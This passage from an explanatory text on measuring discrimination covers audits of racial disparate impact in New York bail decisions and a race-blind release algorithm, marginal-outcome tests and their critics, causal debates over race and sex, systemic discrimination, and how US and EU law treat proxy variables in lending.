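Arnold and colleagues describe the same calculation as rescaling, in which they weight released defendants to make the two groups equally risky. The weights are about 0.90 for released Black defendants who commit misconduct and 1.08 for those who don't, and about 1.13 and 0.93 for the corresponding white defendants. The gap between the weighted release rates is again 4.7 points.

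In the judge-by-judge analysis, which adjusted for court and time, disparate impact accounted for 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap in release rates, or 62 per cent. This was the most conservative estimate, and the straight-line extrapolation gave 5.4 points. Judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants each year to close a gap of 4.2 points that way. An estimated 87 per cent of judges had a disparate impact against Black defendants. The disparate impact tended to be larger among stricter judges and smaller among new ones.

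The conclusion does not depend much on the extrapolation. If white defendants' average risk is 34.6 per cent, Black defendants' would have to be 51.6 per cent, instead of the estimated 43.6, for the disparate impact to disappear. Even without extrapolation, the misconduct rates at a release rate of 90 per cent limit the disparate impact to between 4 and 7 percentage points. The conclusion is less robust to the adjustment for time. When Arnold and colleagues let each judge's behaviour change over the years in more flexible ways, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

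Measured misconduct may itself be biased, because it includes new arrests. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, the audit overstates their risk and understates the disparate impact. Counting only missed court dates, which depend less on the police, gave similar results. (New York law in fact tells judges to consider only this risk.)

### Controlling for criminal history

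Many studies of sentencing and bail compare defendants with similar records and charges. In New York, making this comparison reduces the raw gap from 6.8 to 5.2 points and the estimated disparate impact from 4.2 to 3.5. Arnold and colleagues call the difference included-variable bias, because the comparison holds constant some of the factors through which judges disadvantage Black defendants.

Whether this is a bias depends on the auditor's question. An auditor who wants to know whether judges treat people with the same record differently should hold the record constant. But if the risk of misconduct is the only legitimate reason to detain someone, a longer record does not justify detaining one of two equally risky people and releasing the other.

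The fall of 0.7 points is not the effect of criminal history on release, because records and charges also reflect poverty, neighbourhood and policing, and the analysis adds many record and charge variables at once. To estimate how much an unjustified arrest lowers a person's chance of release years later, a researcher would need something that changes who gets arrested, such as random variation in police patrols.

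### An algorithm that never sees race

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the same method to software. They trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct from a defendant's charges and criminal history, without using race, ethnicity or sex. They set its threshold so that it recommended releasing 73 per cent of defendants, the same share that judges released.

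Auditing the model requires one more extrapolation, because the model may recommend releasing defendants whom judges detained, and their outcomes are unknown. The auditor has to estimate, for each race, the share of defendants whom the model would release and who would then commit misconduct. Arnold and colleagues again extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent, and estimated this share at 22.6 per cent for white defendants and 21.3 per cent for Black defendants.

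The model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This disparate impact was 76 per cent of the overall gap of 10.4 points, and almost twice the judges' own. A simpler model, similar to a tool that many courts use, had a disparate impact of 6.7 points.

Most of the 7.9-point gap comes from people who would commit misconduct. Among them, the model would release about 65 per cent of white defendants (22.6/34.6) and 49 per cent of Black defendants (21.3/43.6). Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap is only 2 or 3 points, and Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. An auditor concerned only with people the model would jail needlessly might therefore find little to object to, but the full measure also counts leniency towards white defendants who would commit misconduct.

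An audit that excluded detained defendants, whose outcomes are missing, would have understated the gap by only 1.2 points.

### Purging the inputs

An auditor who finds such a gap will want to remove it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2025, trace it to the model's inputs. For each input $X_k$, such as the number of previous convictions, they estimate

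$$X_k = m_k + \Gamma_k A + \psi_k Y^* + \text{error},$$

where $A$ is 1 for Black defendants and $Y^*$ is misconduct potential. $\Gamma_k$ is the difference in the input between Black and white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. If the model's risk score is $\sum_k c_k X_k$, the gap in scores between equally risky defendants is $\sum_k c_k\Gamma_k$. Suppose Black defendants have half a conviction more than equally risky white defendants, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score. This input then contributes 2 points to the gap.

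The remedy is to purge every input by replacing it with $X_k - \Gamma_k A$, and then refit the model. The purged inputs no longer differ between equally risky groups, so any weighted sum of them doesn't either. An ordinary model with twelve common inputs scored Black defendants 2.5 points riskier than equally risky white defendants, and purging the inputs removed this gap.

The new model's mean squared error was also 12.1 per cent lower, because Arnold and colleagues had corrected for the missing outcomes of people in jail. That correction alone lowered the error by 12.5 per cent, so purging made the model very slightly less accurate, although they call the overall improvement a rare "free lunch".

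The purge subtracts a different quantity from the one subtracted in the corrected predictor $X - \beta P$, although the two methods look similar. In the lending example, suppose members of the racial group have credit scores 15 points lower than other applicants who are equally likely to repay. Purging adds 15 points to every member's score, whereas removing the proxy effect adds 10 points to any applicant's score, regardless of race, for each step of neighbourhood disadvantage.

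| Applicant | Credit score | Purged | Proxy effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group member at disadvantage 5 | 640 | 655 | 690 |
| Non-member at disadvantage 5 | 640 | 640 | 690 |
| Non-member at disadvantage 3 | 660 | 660 | 690 |

After the purge, each step to a worse address still lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, so the score still exhibits proxy discrimination. Removing the proxy effect may still leave group members with lower scores than equally creditworthy people outside the group. A lender who meets one standard therefore may not meet the other.

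The methods also need instruments for different reasons. The proxy effect $\beta$ is causal, so the auditor needs something that moves people between neighbourhoods. $\Gamma$ is only a difference between groups, and the random assignment of judges helps to fill in missing outcomes. If lenders knew which of all their applicants would repay, they could calculate $\Gamma$ with an ordinary regression, but they would still need the housing lottery to estimate $\beta$.

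Purging requires giving the model each person's race, and two defendants with identical records can get different scores because their races differ. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that courts might find this illegal, even though leaving the inputs alone might also be illegal because of the disparate impact. Removing the proxy effect uses the address instead of race, but it creates the problem with reviewers described earlier.

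### How bail conditions could violate exclusion

In this design, the exclusion restriction requires that a judge affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining the defendant. But judges also set the terms of release, which can be a promise to return, cash bail or a supervised release programme. These terms can affect misconduct too, since a defendant who would lose 2,000 dollars by missing court has an extra reason to turn up. About a fifth of the defendants released in New York had posted bail.

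Suppose that without such conditions, misconduct would be 26 per cent among people released by judges who release 70 per cent of defendants, and 36 per cent among those released by judges who release 90 per cent. Suppose also that stricter judges rely more on cash bail, which lowers these figures by 4 points and 1 point respectively. The auditor then sees 22 and 35 per cent, and extending the line to a 100 per cent release rate gives 41.5 per cent instead of 41. That error is small, but it could matter more if judges used bail differently for Black and white defendants, because the audit depends on the difference between the two groups' risks.

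Arnold and colleagues regard the assumption as untestable but reasonable. Bail judges make only this one decision, and other officials handle the later stages of a case under separate schedules. Misconduct before trial happens soon after the hearing, which leaves less time for other influences. Arnold and colleagues also cite two studies that found no separate effect of the amount of bail on defendants' outcomes. In the New York data, white and Black defendants were released on very similar terms.

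They also repeated the analysis counting only release without cash bail as release, so that nearly everyone whose misconduct they counted had been released on the same terms. Disparate impact then accounted for 3.2 points of a 5.8-point gap, or 55 per cent, so differences in the use of bail are unlikely to explain the main result.

### Comparing borderline defendants

An earlier study used judges to test for a narrower kind of discrimination. The economist Gary Becker had suggested that a biased decision-maker must hold one group to a stricter standard, and that this should show up in borderline cases. If a judge releases white defendants with up to a 50 per cent risk of misconduct but Black defendants only up to 40 per cent, the riskiest white defendants she releases will commit misconduct more often than the riskiest Black defendants she releases. Comparing misconduct rates in these borderline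 cases is called a marginal-outcome test.

Comparing misconduct rates among all released defendants, rather than those at the margin of release, can be misleading. Suppose a judge releases every defendant whose risk of misconduct is below 40 per cent. If most white defendants have a risk of 10 per cent and most Black defendants a risk of 25 per cent, released Black defendants will commit more misconduct on average, even though the judge applies the same limit to both groups.

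Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used differences in leniency between judges to isolate borderline cases. Their test requires estimates for these cases alone, so it isn't weakened by the fact that instrumental estimates cover only compliers, which is usually a drawback. In Miami and Philadelphia, according to the 2017 working paper, release raised the chance of rearrest by 24.6 percentage points for borderline white defendants and by 4.9 points for borderline Black defendants, a gap of 19.8 points (the figures are rounded). They attribute the gap mainly to exaggerated beliefs about how dangerous Black defendants are. One reason they give is that the gap was larger among inexperienced judges.

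The test relies on monotonicity, the assumption that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. If this held, judges with the same release rate would see the same rate of misconduct, apart from chance. In the New York data they don't, and formal tests decisively reject monotonicity for both races. The estimate of 4.2 points does not need this assumption, because it uses only the overall trend across judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also found that a model of the New York judges gave similar average results with and without monotonicity, so its failure may not have affected the earlier study's results much.

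### What counts as bias?

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) argued in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that even if a researcher knew the misconduct rates of borderline defendants perfectly, comparing them across races might not reveal whether judges are racially biased, because judges may care about more than misconduct.

Suppose a judge accepts a higher risk for defendants with jobs, because they could lose those jobs if jailed. In the table, judge 1 applies the same rules to both races, and judge 2 is 5 points stricter with Black defendants.

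| | Highest risk accepted, with a job | Highest risk accepted, without | Share of borderline cases with a job | Misconduct in borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, white | 40% | 20% | 75% | 35% |
| Judge 1, Black | 40% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Judge 2, white | 40% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Judge 2, Black | 35% | 15% | 75% | 30% |

The test wrongly indicates that judge 1 is biased against Black defendants and judge 2 against white defendants. This can happen even if jobs are equally common in the two groups, because the result depends on which defendants are borderline cases.

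Canay and colleagues show that the test works if each judge has a single limit for all defendants of the same race, apart from differences that the researcher can observe and adjust for. This demanding condition fails if a judge is biased against people who are overweight or speak in a certain way, or gives family ties more weight for some defendants than for others. It also fails if judges misjudge certain kinds of cases, and other research suggests they underestimate the risk from people with a minor current charge and a serious record.

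Researchers can check the condition against data. If judges rank people by their true risk and release the safest first, misconduct in borderline cases must rise steadily with the release rate. Canay and colleagues note that the estimates for Miami and Philadelphia do not appear to rise this way.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, replied that their critics' definition of racial bias was incomplete and differed from their own. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, then developed a broader definition. Under this definition, a judge is racially biased if her decisions can't be explained by accurate predictions of misconduct and the same risk limit for every defendant. They can't be explained this way if borderline white and Black defendants have different misconduct rates.

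By this definition, judge 1 is racially biased, although she applies the same rules to both races. Hull accepts that the test can't separate prejudice from mistaken beliefs or from attention to something other than misconduct. He argues that the result is still useful because it shows that a judge is not carrying out her legal task accurately and evenly. He objects that the critics' definition depends on specifying everything a judge knows. A judge who overlooks part of a file but predicts accurately from the rest, and applies one limit to everyone, would pass his test, but under the critics' analysis the test would be uninformative about her.

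Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to call the result racial prejudice. If the design is sound, the test can show that, at the margin, the white defendants a court releases are riskier than the Black defendants it releases. Calling this prejudice would also require evidence that judges were not responding to defendants' jobs or families, or to the seriousness of the crimes they might commit if released.

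Passing the test does not rule out disparate impact. Hull describes a study of Texas traffic stops in which searches of borderline white and minority drivers were equally likely to find contraband. Troopers appeared to pick drivers to search almost at random, but they searched minority drivers more often, so innocent minority drivers were searched more often too.

Holding borderline defendants of both races to the same standard can reverse a disparate impact. In the model of New York that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated, 65.1 per cent of borderline white defendants would commit misconduct, compared with 57.6 per cent of borderline Black defendants. When they simulated releasing more Black defendants until these rates were equal, the disparate impact changed from 4.7 percentage points against Black defendants to 4.2 percentage points against white defendants. This happens because judges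 predict misconduct less precisely for Black defendants and so rely more on the group's average risk. That average is below the limit for release, so judges release more Black defendants who go on to commit misconduct.

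## Does an estimated effect show that a system is unfair?

Two auditors can accept the same causal estimates and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a system is fair. Suppose a lender bases its decisions only on credit scores. In one city, neighbourhoods have no effect on credit scores, but belonging to a particular racial group lowers them by 20 points through other routes. In a second city, each step of neighbourhood disadvantage lowers the score by 10 points, and group membership affects scores only by affecting where people live.

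An auditor who regards the neighbourhood as a proxy will object to the lender in the second city but not in the first. Another auditor may think it fair to consider the neighbourhood, perhaps because the house secures the loan, but unfair for race to affect the score in any other way. This auditor will object to the lender in the first city but not in the second.

### Which influences need a justification?

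The first auditor takes the benevolent viewpoint of Kilbertus and colleagues and accepts any influence of the protected attribute that nobody has labelled. The second takes their sceptical viewpoint and rejects such influence. Kilbertus and colleagues use the term "resolving variable" for a variable that the sceptic accepts as legitimate, such as the neighbourhood here.

The strictness of the sceptical viewpoint depends on which variables the auditor accepts as resolving. If the auditor accepts none, the attribute must not influence the decision at all, which is the causal counterpart of demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions in both groups). If the auditor accepts only the true outcome, such as whether the applicant would repay, the requirement is a causal counterpart of equalised odds (equal error rates in both groups).

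The two viewpoints also lead to different remedies. In the main example, group members lose 20 points through their neighbourhoods and another 20 in other ways. A benevolent auditor who regards the neighbourhood as a proxy wants the lender to use $X + 10P$. A sceptical auditor who accepts the neighbourhood wants $X + 20A$, which requires the lender to know each applicant's race. If the lender doesn't know it, the paper's procedure removes the unresolved influence by dropping the credit score and scoring people on their neighbourhood alone. A benevolent auditor would consider that score worse than the original.

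Statistical tests can't determine which viewpoint is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no test based only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables can generally show whether a predictor meets the sceptical standard. Their example describes two possible worlds that produce identical records. The best predictor copies a legitimate feature in one world and adds group membership to a different feature in the other.

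Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, applies the sceptical viewpoint to exam questions. If one group does worse on a question because its members have less of the ability the exam is meant to measure, the influence through ability is permissible, but any direct influence of group membership is unfair. Suk adds that this analysis helps only if the causal graph is accurate and a judgement about the exam's purpose justifies the permissible paths.

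### What counts as proxy discrimination?

Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by the effect of an intervention on the proxy, but other researchers use the term differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys their definitions and finds that they variously depend on association, causation and intention.

Some authors define a proxy for a protected attribute as any variable associated with it, which is too broad. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than in others, but Tschantz finds it odd to call a test for the variant a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict the disease. The association also depends on the population. A variable might be unrelated to race in Georgia as a whole but strongly related to it in Atlanta.

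A causal definition of a proxy can be too narrow. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Tschantz considers this willingness a reasonable proxy for healthcare costs, although both depend on good health and neither causes the other. Kilbertus and colleagues would not count it, because they require a proxy to be a consequence of the attribute it stands for.

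Causal definitions also differ on what it means for a model to use a proxy. Some consider the proxy's effect with all other inputs held fixed, while Kilbertus and colleagues consider its total effect. The same lender can pass one test and fail the other.

Another approach compares a model's weight on the proxy with and without the protected attribute among the inputs. In the running example, a regression that predicts credit scores gives the neighbourhood a weight of −15 when race is missing and −10 when it is included. By this approach, only 5 of the 15 points stand in for race. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, all 15 would be objectionable, because the prediction changes by that much when a person moves one step.

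Other definitions depend on why a decision-maker uses the variable. Deborah Hellman's definition requires that someone select one group in order to reach another. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz require that the variable be useful at least partly because of its link with the protected group, whether or not anyone intended this. An insurer that charges more to members of a Huntington's disease support group would meet their definition, because membership predicts costs only by revealing who has the gene.

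Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" covers a cluster of related concerns and has no single correct definition. He doubts that anyone could base a general ban on the term, because a precise definition would either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. An estimate of $\beta$ addresses only one of these concerns, and an auditor who reports it as a measure of proxy discrimination should say which one.

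### Can race or sex be a cause?

The graph for the running example has arrows from group membership to other variables, so it treats race as a cause. This conflicts with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", coined by the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, because nobody can assign race in an experiment.

It is also unclear what such an experiment should change. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses an imaginary experiment that alters a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. That child would lead a different life and might never apply for the same job, so the experiment could not show whether an employer discriminated against a particular applicant.

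The usual reply is that researchers can change something else:

- James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed changing the decision-maker's perception of a person's race.
- Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can change separately.
- Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson considered changing social conditions instead. Their question is how much of a racial gap would remain if both groups had grown up with the same distribution of family and neighbourhood wealth.
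- Kilbertus and colleagues, who cite VanderWeele and Robinson, propose intervening on proxies.

The last reply works well for estimating $\beta$, because a housing lottery changes people's addresses without changing their race. Weinberger finds the first two replies incomplete. An employer's perception of an applicant's race can affect the hiring decision, but it can't explain why the applicant has fewer qualifications, which may be due to earlier discrimination by others. And if a name is one stick in the bundle, it is unclear why researchers replace Emily with Lakisha rather than with any other name.

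### When the attribute consists of its supposed effects

Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018) that the practical difficulty of changing someone's race was never the real problem. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain their alternative objection with an analogy in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* A causal graph might contain an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. Causal models assume modularity, which means that one arrow can be changed without changing the rest of the graph. Under this assumption, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects even if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the relation is constitutive, like the relation between hydrogen and water, rather than causal.

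Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex and race. The standard graph for the Berkeley admissions data has an arrow from sex to choice of department, but they argue that the association of maths with men is part of what sex means as a social category. Without such associations, they say, a direct effect of sex would not be a distinctive kind of wrong. Rejecting applicants because they have attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would be discrimination in the morally serious sense only if society also treated such people as a type, for example by steering them away from maths. If they are right, an auditor who removes the "indirect effects" of sex to isolate the direct one also removes what made the direct effect objectionable.

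This objection also applies to the housing audit, though less than to the Berkeley one. Some philosophers think housing conditions are part of what constitutes race. On their view, the arrow from race to neighbourhood is not causal, and it makes little sense to say that half of the 40-point gap comes from neighbourhoods and half from race by other routes. A lottery can still show what happens to people who move, but it moves a small number of people within a segregated city, whereas proxy discrimination is defined by what would happen if every applicant lived in the same kind of neighbourhood. In a city without segregation, living in a particular place might mean something different to employers and lenders, and $\beta$ might change too.

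### Changing the signal

Weinberger accepts that race is socially constructed but denies that this rules out causal tests. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Collectors pay more for originals because of a social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But a researcher can test whether authenticity affects the price by listing an original as a forgery, which changes a signal of authenticity to what it would be if the painting were fake.

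An audit with invented CVs changes the name to one that the applicant might plausibly have had as a member of another race. This explains why the researchers choose those particular names, and how the study can measure an effect of race without changing anyone's race.

The method works only if researchers can list the signals that matter. Some academics restaged the first US presidential debate of 2016 with a woman playing Donald Trump and a man playing Hillary Clinton, each copying the original words and gestures. Many audience members disliked the male Clinton more than the real one, partly because he smiled so much. But people interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's, so a fair test might have to change the smiles too, and then many other signals. Weinberger concedes that when the list of signals becomes open-ended, claims about discrimination have no clear causal meaning.

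Even when the list is short, someone has to choose the comparison. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, but a woman married to a woman would not. Weinberger argues that facts about the individual can't determine which comparison is right for a claim of sex discrimination. The US Supreme Court used the first comparison in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), where it said the legal test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*).

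A newer reply from Mossé and colleagues treats race as a summary of many lower-level attributes. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Being crimson does not cause an object to be red, but redness still causes the pecking, because replacing any red shade with any blue one has the same effect. An audit study can likewise measure an effect of race if different ways of changing the underlying attributes would have about the same effect on employers.

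That condition may not hold. Suppose changing only the name on a CV from a Black one to a white one raises the callback rate by 3 percentage points, while changing the name and also replacing a historically Black university with another of equal standing raises it by 5. The study then has no single effect of race to report. Researchers using the framework would have to decide for themselves which change to make and state their choice, which others could then dispute.

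Both sides hold that a test of discrimination depends on normative assumptions. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that they do not consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible, but they object to tests that leave out a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires in light of it. Weinberger also says that a test which holds qualifications fixed makes the normative assumption that an employer may take those qualifications into account. His reply seems sufficient for an experiment with names on CVs, but it is less convincing for a full loan file, in which almost every entry could be a signal of race.

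### A neutral rule with unequal inputs

A system can disadvantage a group even if race has no direct effect on its decisions. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. Although the rule was the same for everyone, it excluded Black employees who could do the work but lacked a diploma partly because of discrimination in schools.

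In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) developed a way to measure total discrimination, which is the gap in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups. Part of this gap may be direct, meaning that the decision-maker responds to group membership itself. The rest is systemic, meaning that discrimination elsewhere has affected the other information the decision-maker uses. The disparate impact found in New York bail decisions is a measure of total discrimination, where defendants count as equally qualified if they have the same risk of misconduct.

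In a 2023 version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues tested the method on hiring managers. They drew on an earlier experiment by Devah Pager, in which Black applicants were less likely than equally qualified white applicants to progress towards entry-level jobs. They then created three sets of CVs:

| Set | Names | Entry-level work experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | White | What white workers would have |
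| B | Black | What white workers would have |
| C | Black | What Black workers would have after the discrimination that Pager found |

The managers rated how likely they were to hire each applicant. Set C scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than set A. An ordinary audit would measure only the gap between A and B, which was small and not statistically significant. Nearly all the discrimination was therefore systemic, even though the researchers had told the managers about Pager's findings and explained how they had generated the work histories.

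Discrimination by one company can also affect decisions at another that treats everyone alike. In another experiment, participants who expected one company to underpay their group put in less effort and so earned less from a second company that paid both groups by the same rule.

In the published version, Bohren and colleagues report field experiments. In one, employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to get the experience that later employers valued.

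Bohren and colleagues say that researchers have to choose what "equally qualified" means, and the size of systemic discrimination depends on that choice. The choice also affects how an auditor should interpret $\beta$. Suppose that each step of neighbourhood disadvantage lowers credit scores by 10 points only because local landlords don't report rent payments to credit bureaus. People in poor neighbourhoods are then safer borrowers than their scores indicate, and adding 10 points per step makes the scores more accurate.

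Suppose instead that living in a poor neighbourhood lowers people's earnings and makes them less able to repay. If the relevant qualification is their present ability to repay, the 10 points reflect a real difference in qualifications. If it is the ability they would have had with the same opportunities as everyone else, the loss is part of the discrimination.

The lottery gives $\beta = -10$ in both cases. Repayment records could help distinguish them. If the neighbourhood affects only the score, winners should default more often than losers with the same credit score, because winning has raised their scores without making them safer borrowers. But even perfect records would not show which qualification a lender ought to use.

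### How discrimination law treats proxies

The legal significance of an estimate depends on the country and the kind of loan. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which usually requires intent, from disparate impact, which does not. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that under Regulation B's old effects test, a lender could defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet.

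The rule that took effect in July 2026 removed this test. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new commentary makes an exception for neutral criteria that are proxies for protected characteristics and are designed or applied with discriminatory intent. To show that a car lender violated the federal rule, an auditor would therefore need evidence of the lender's intent as well as evidence that neighbourhoods lower credit scores. Lenders may still check their models for proxies, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

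Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court allowed these claims in 2015, and Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the new rule does not affect that Act or similar state laws. In such a case, an estimate of $\beta$ could help show that the lender has a less harmful alternative, $X + 10P$. But the lender may be able to justify the original score. Tschantz cites several legal scholars who think companies can usually defend a model by arguing that it predicts what they need to know.

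The corrected predictor might also carry a legal risk. It gives extra points to people in poor neighbourhoods, where more members of the racial group live, and an opponent could argue that the lender deliberately used neighbourhood as a proxy for race to favour that group. The lender could answer that the adjustment is the same for every race and only removes the effect of the address. It is unclear which argument would succeed.

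European law puts less emphasis on intent. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain that direct discrimination in the European Union can be unintentional and that defendants generally cannot defend it as justified. A claim of direct discrimination can be based on a proxy if the proxy has an "inextricable link" with a protected characteristic, as pregnancy has with sex.

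British courts have interpreted this strictly, requiring that everyone the criterion disadvantages belong to the protected group. In James v Eastleigh, a swimming pool gave free entry to people above the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy discriminated directly against men, because only men aged 60 to 64 lost out. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. It found that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination, even though some people might wear such signs for political reasons. But it has ruled that a person's country of birth is not inextricably linked to their ethnic origin.

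A neighbourhood would almost certainly fail this test, since people of every race live in most neighbourhoods. Using it could still be indirect discrimination, which a company can justify if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. Either way, an auditor of direct discrimination would have little use for $\beta$, because Weerts and colleagues' test for whether a model uses a proxy concerns only the proxy's influence on the model's output, which the auditor can measure by querying the model. The effect of neighbourhoods on credit scores is more relevant to a claim of indirect discrimination, where it could help to explain why a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage.
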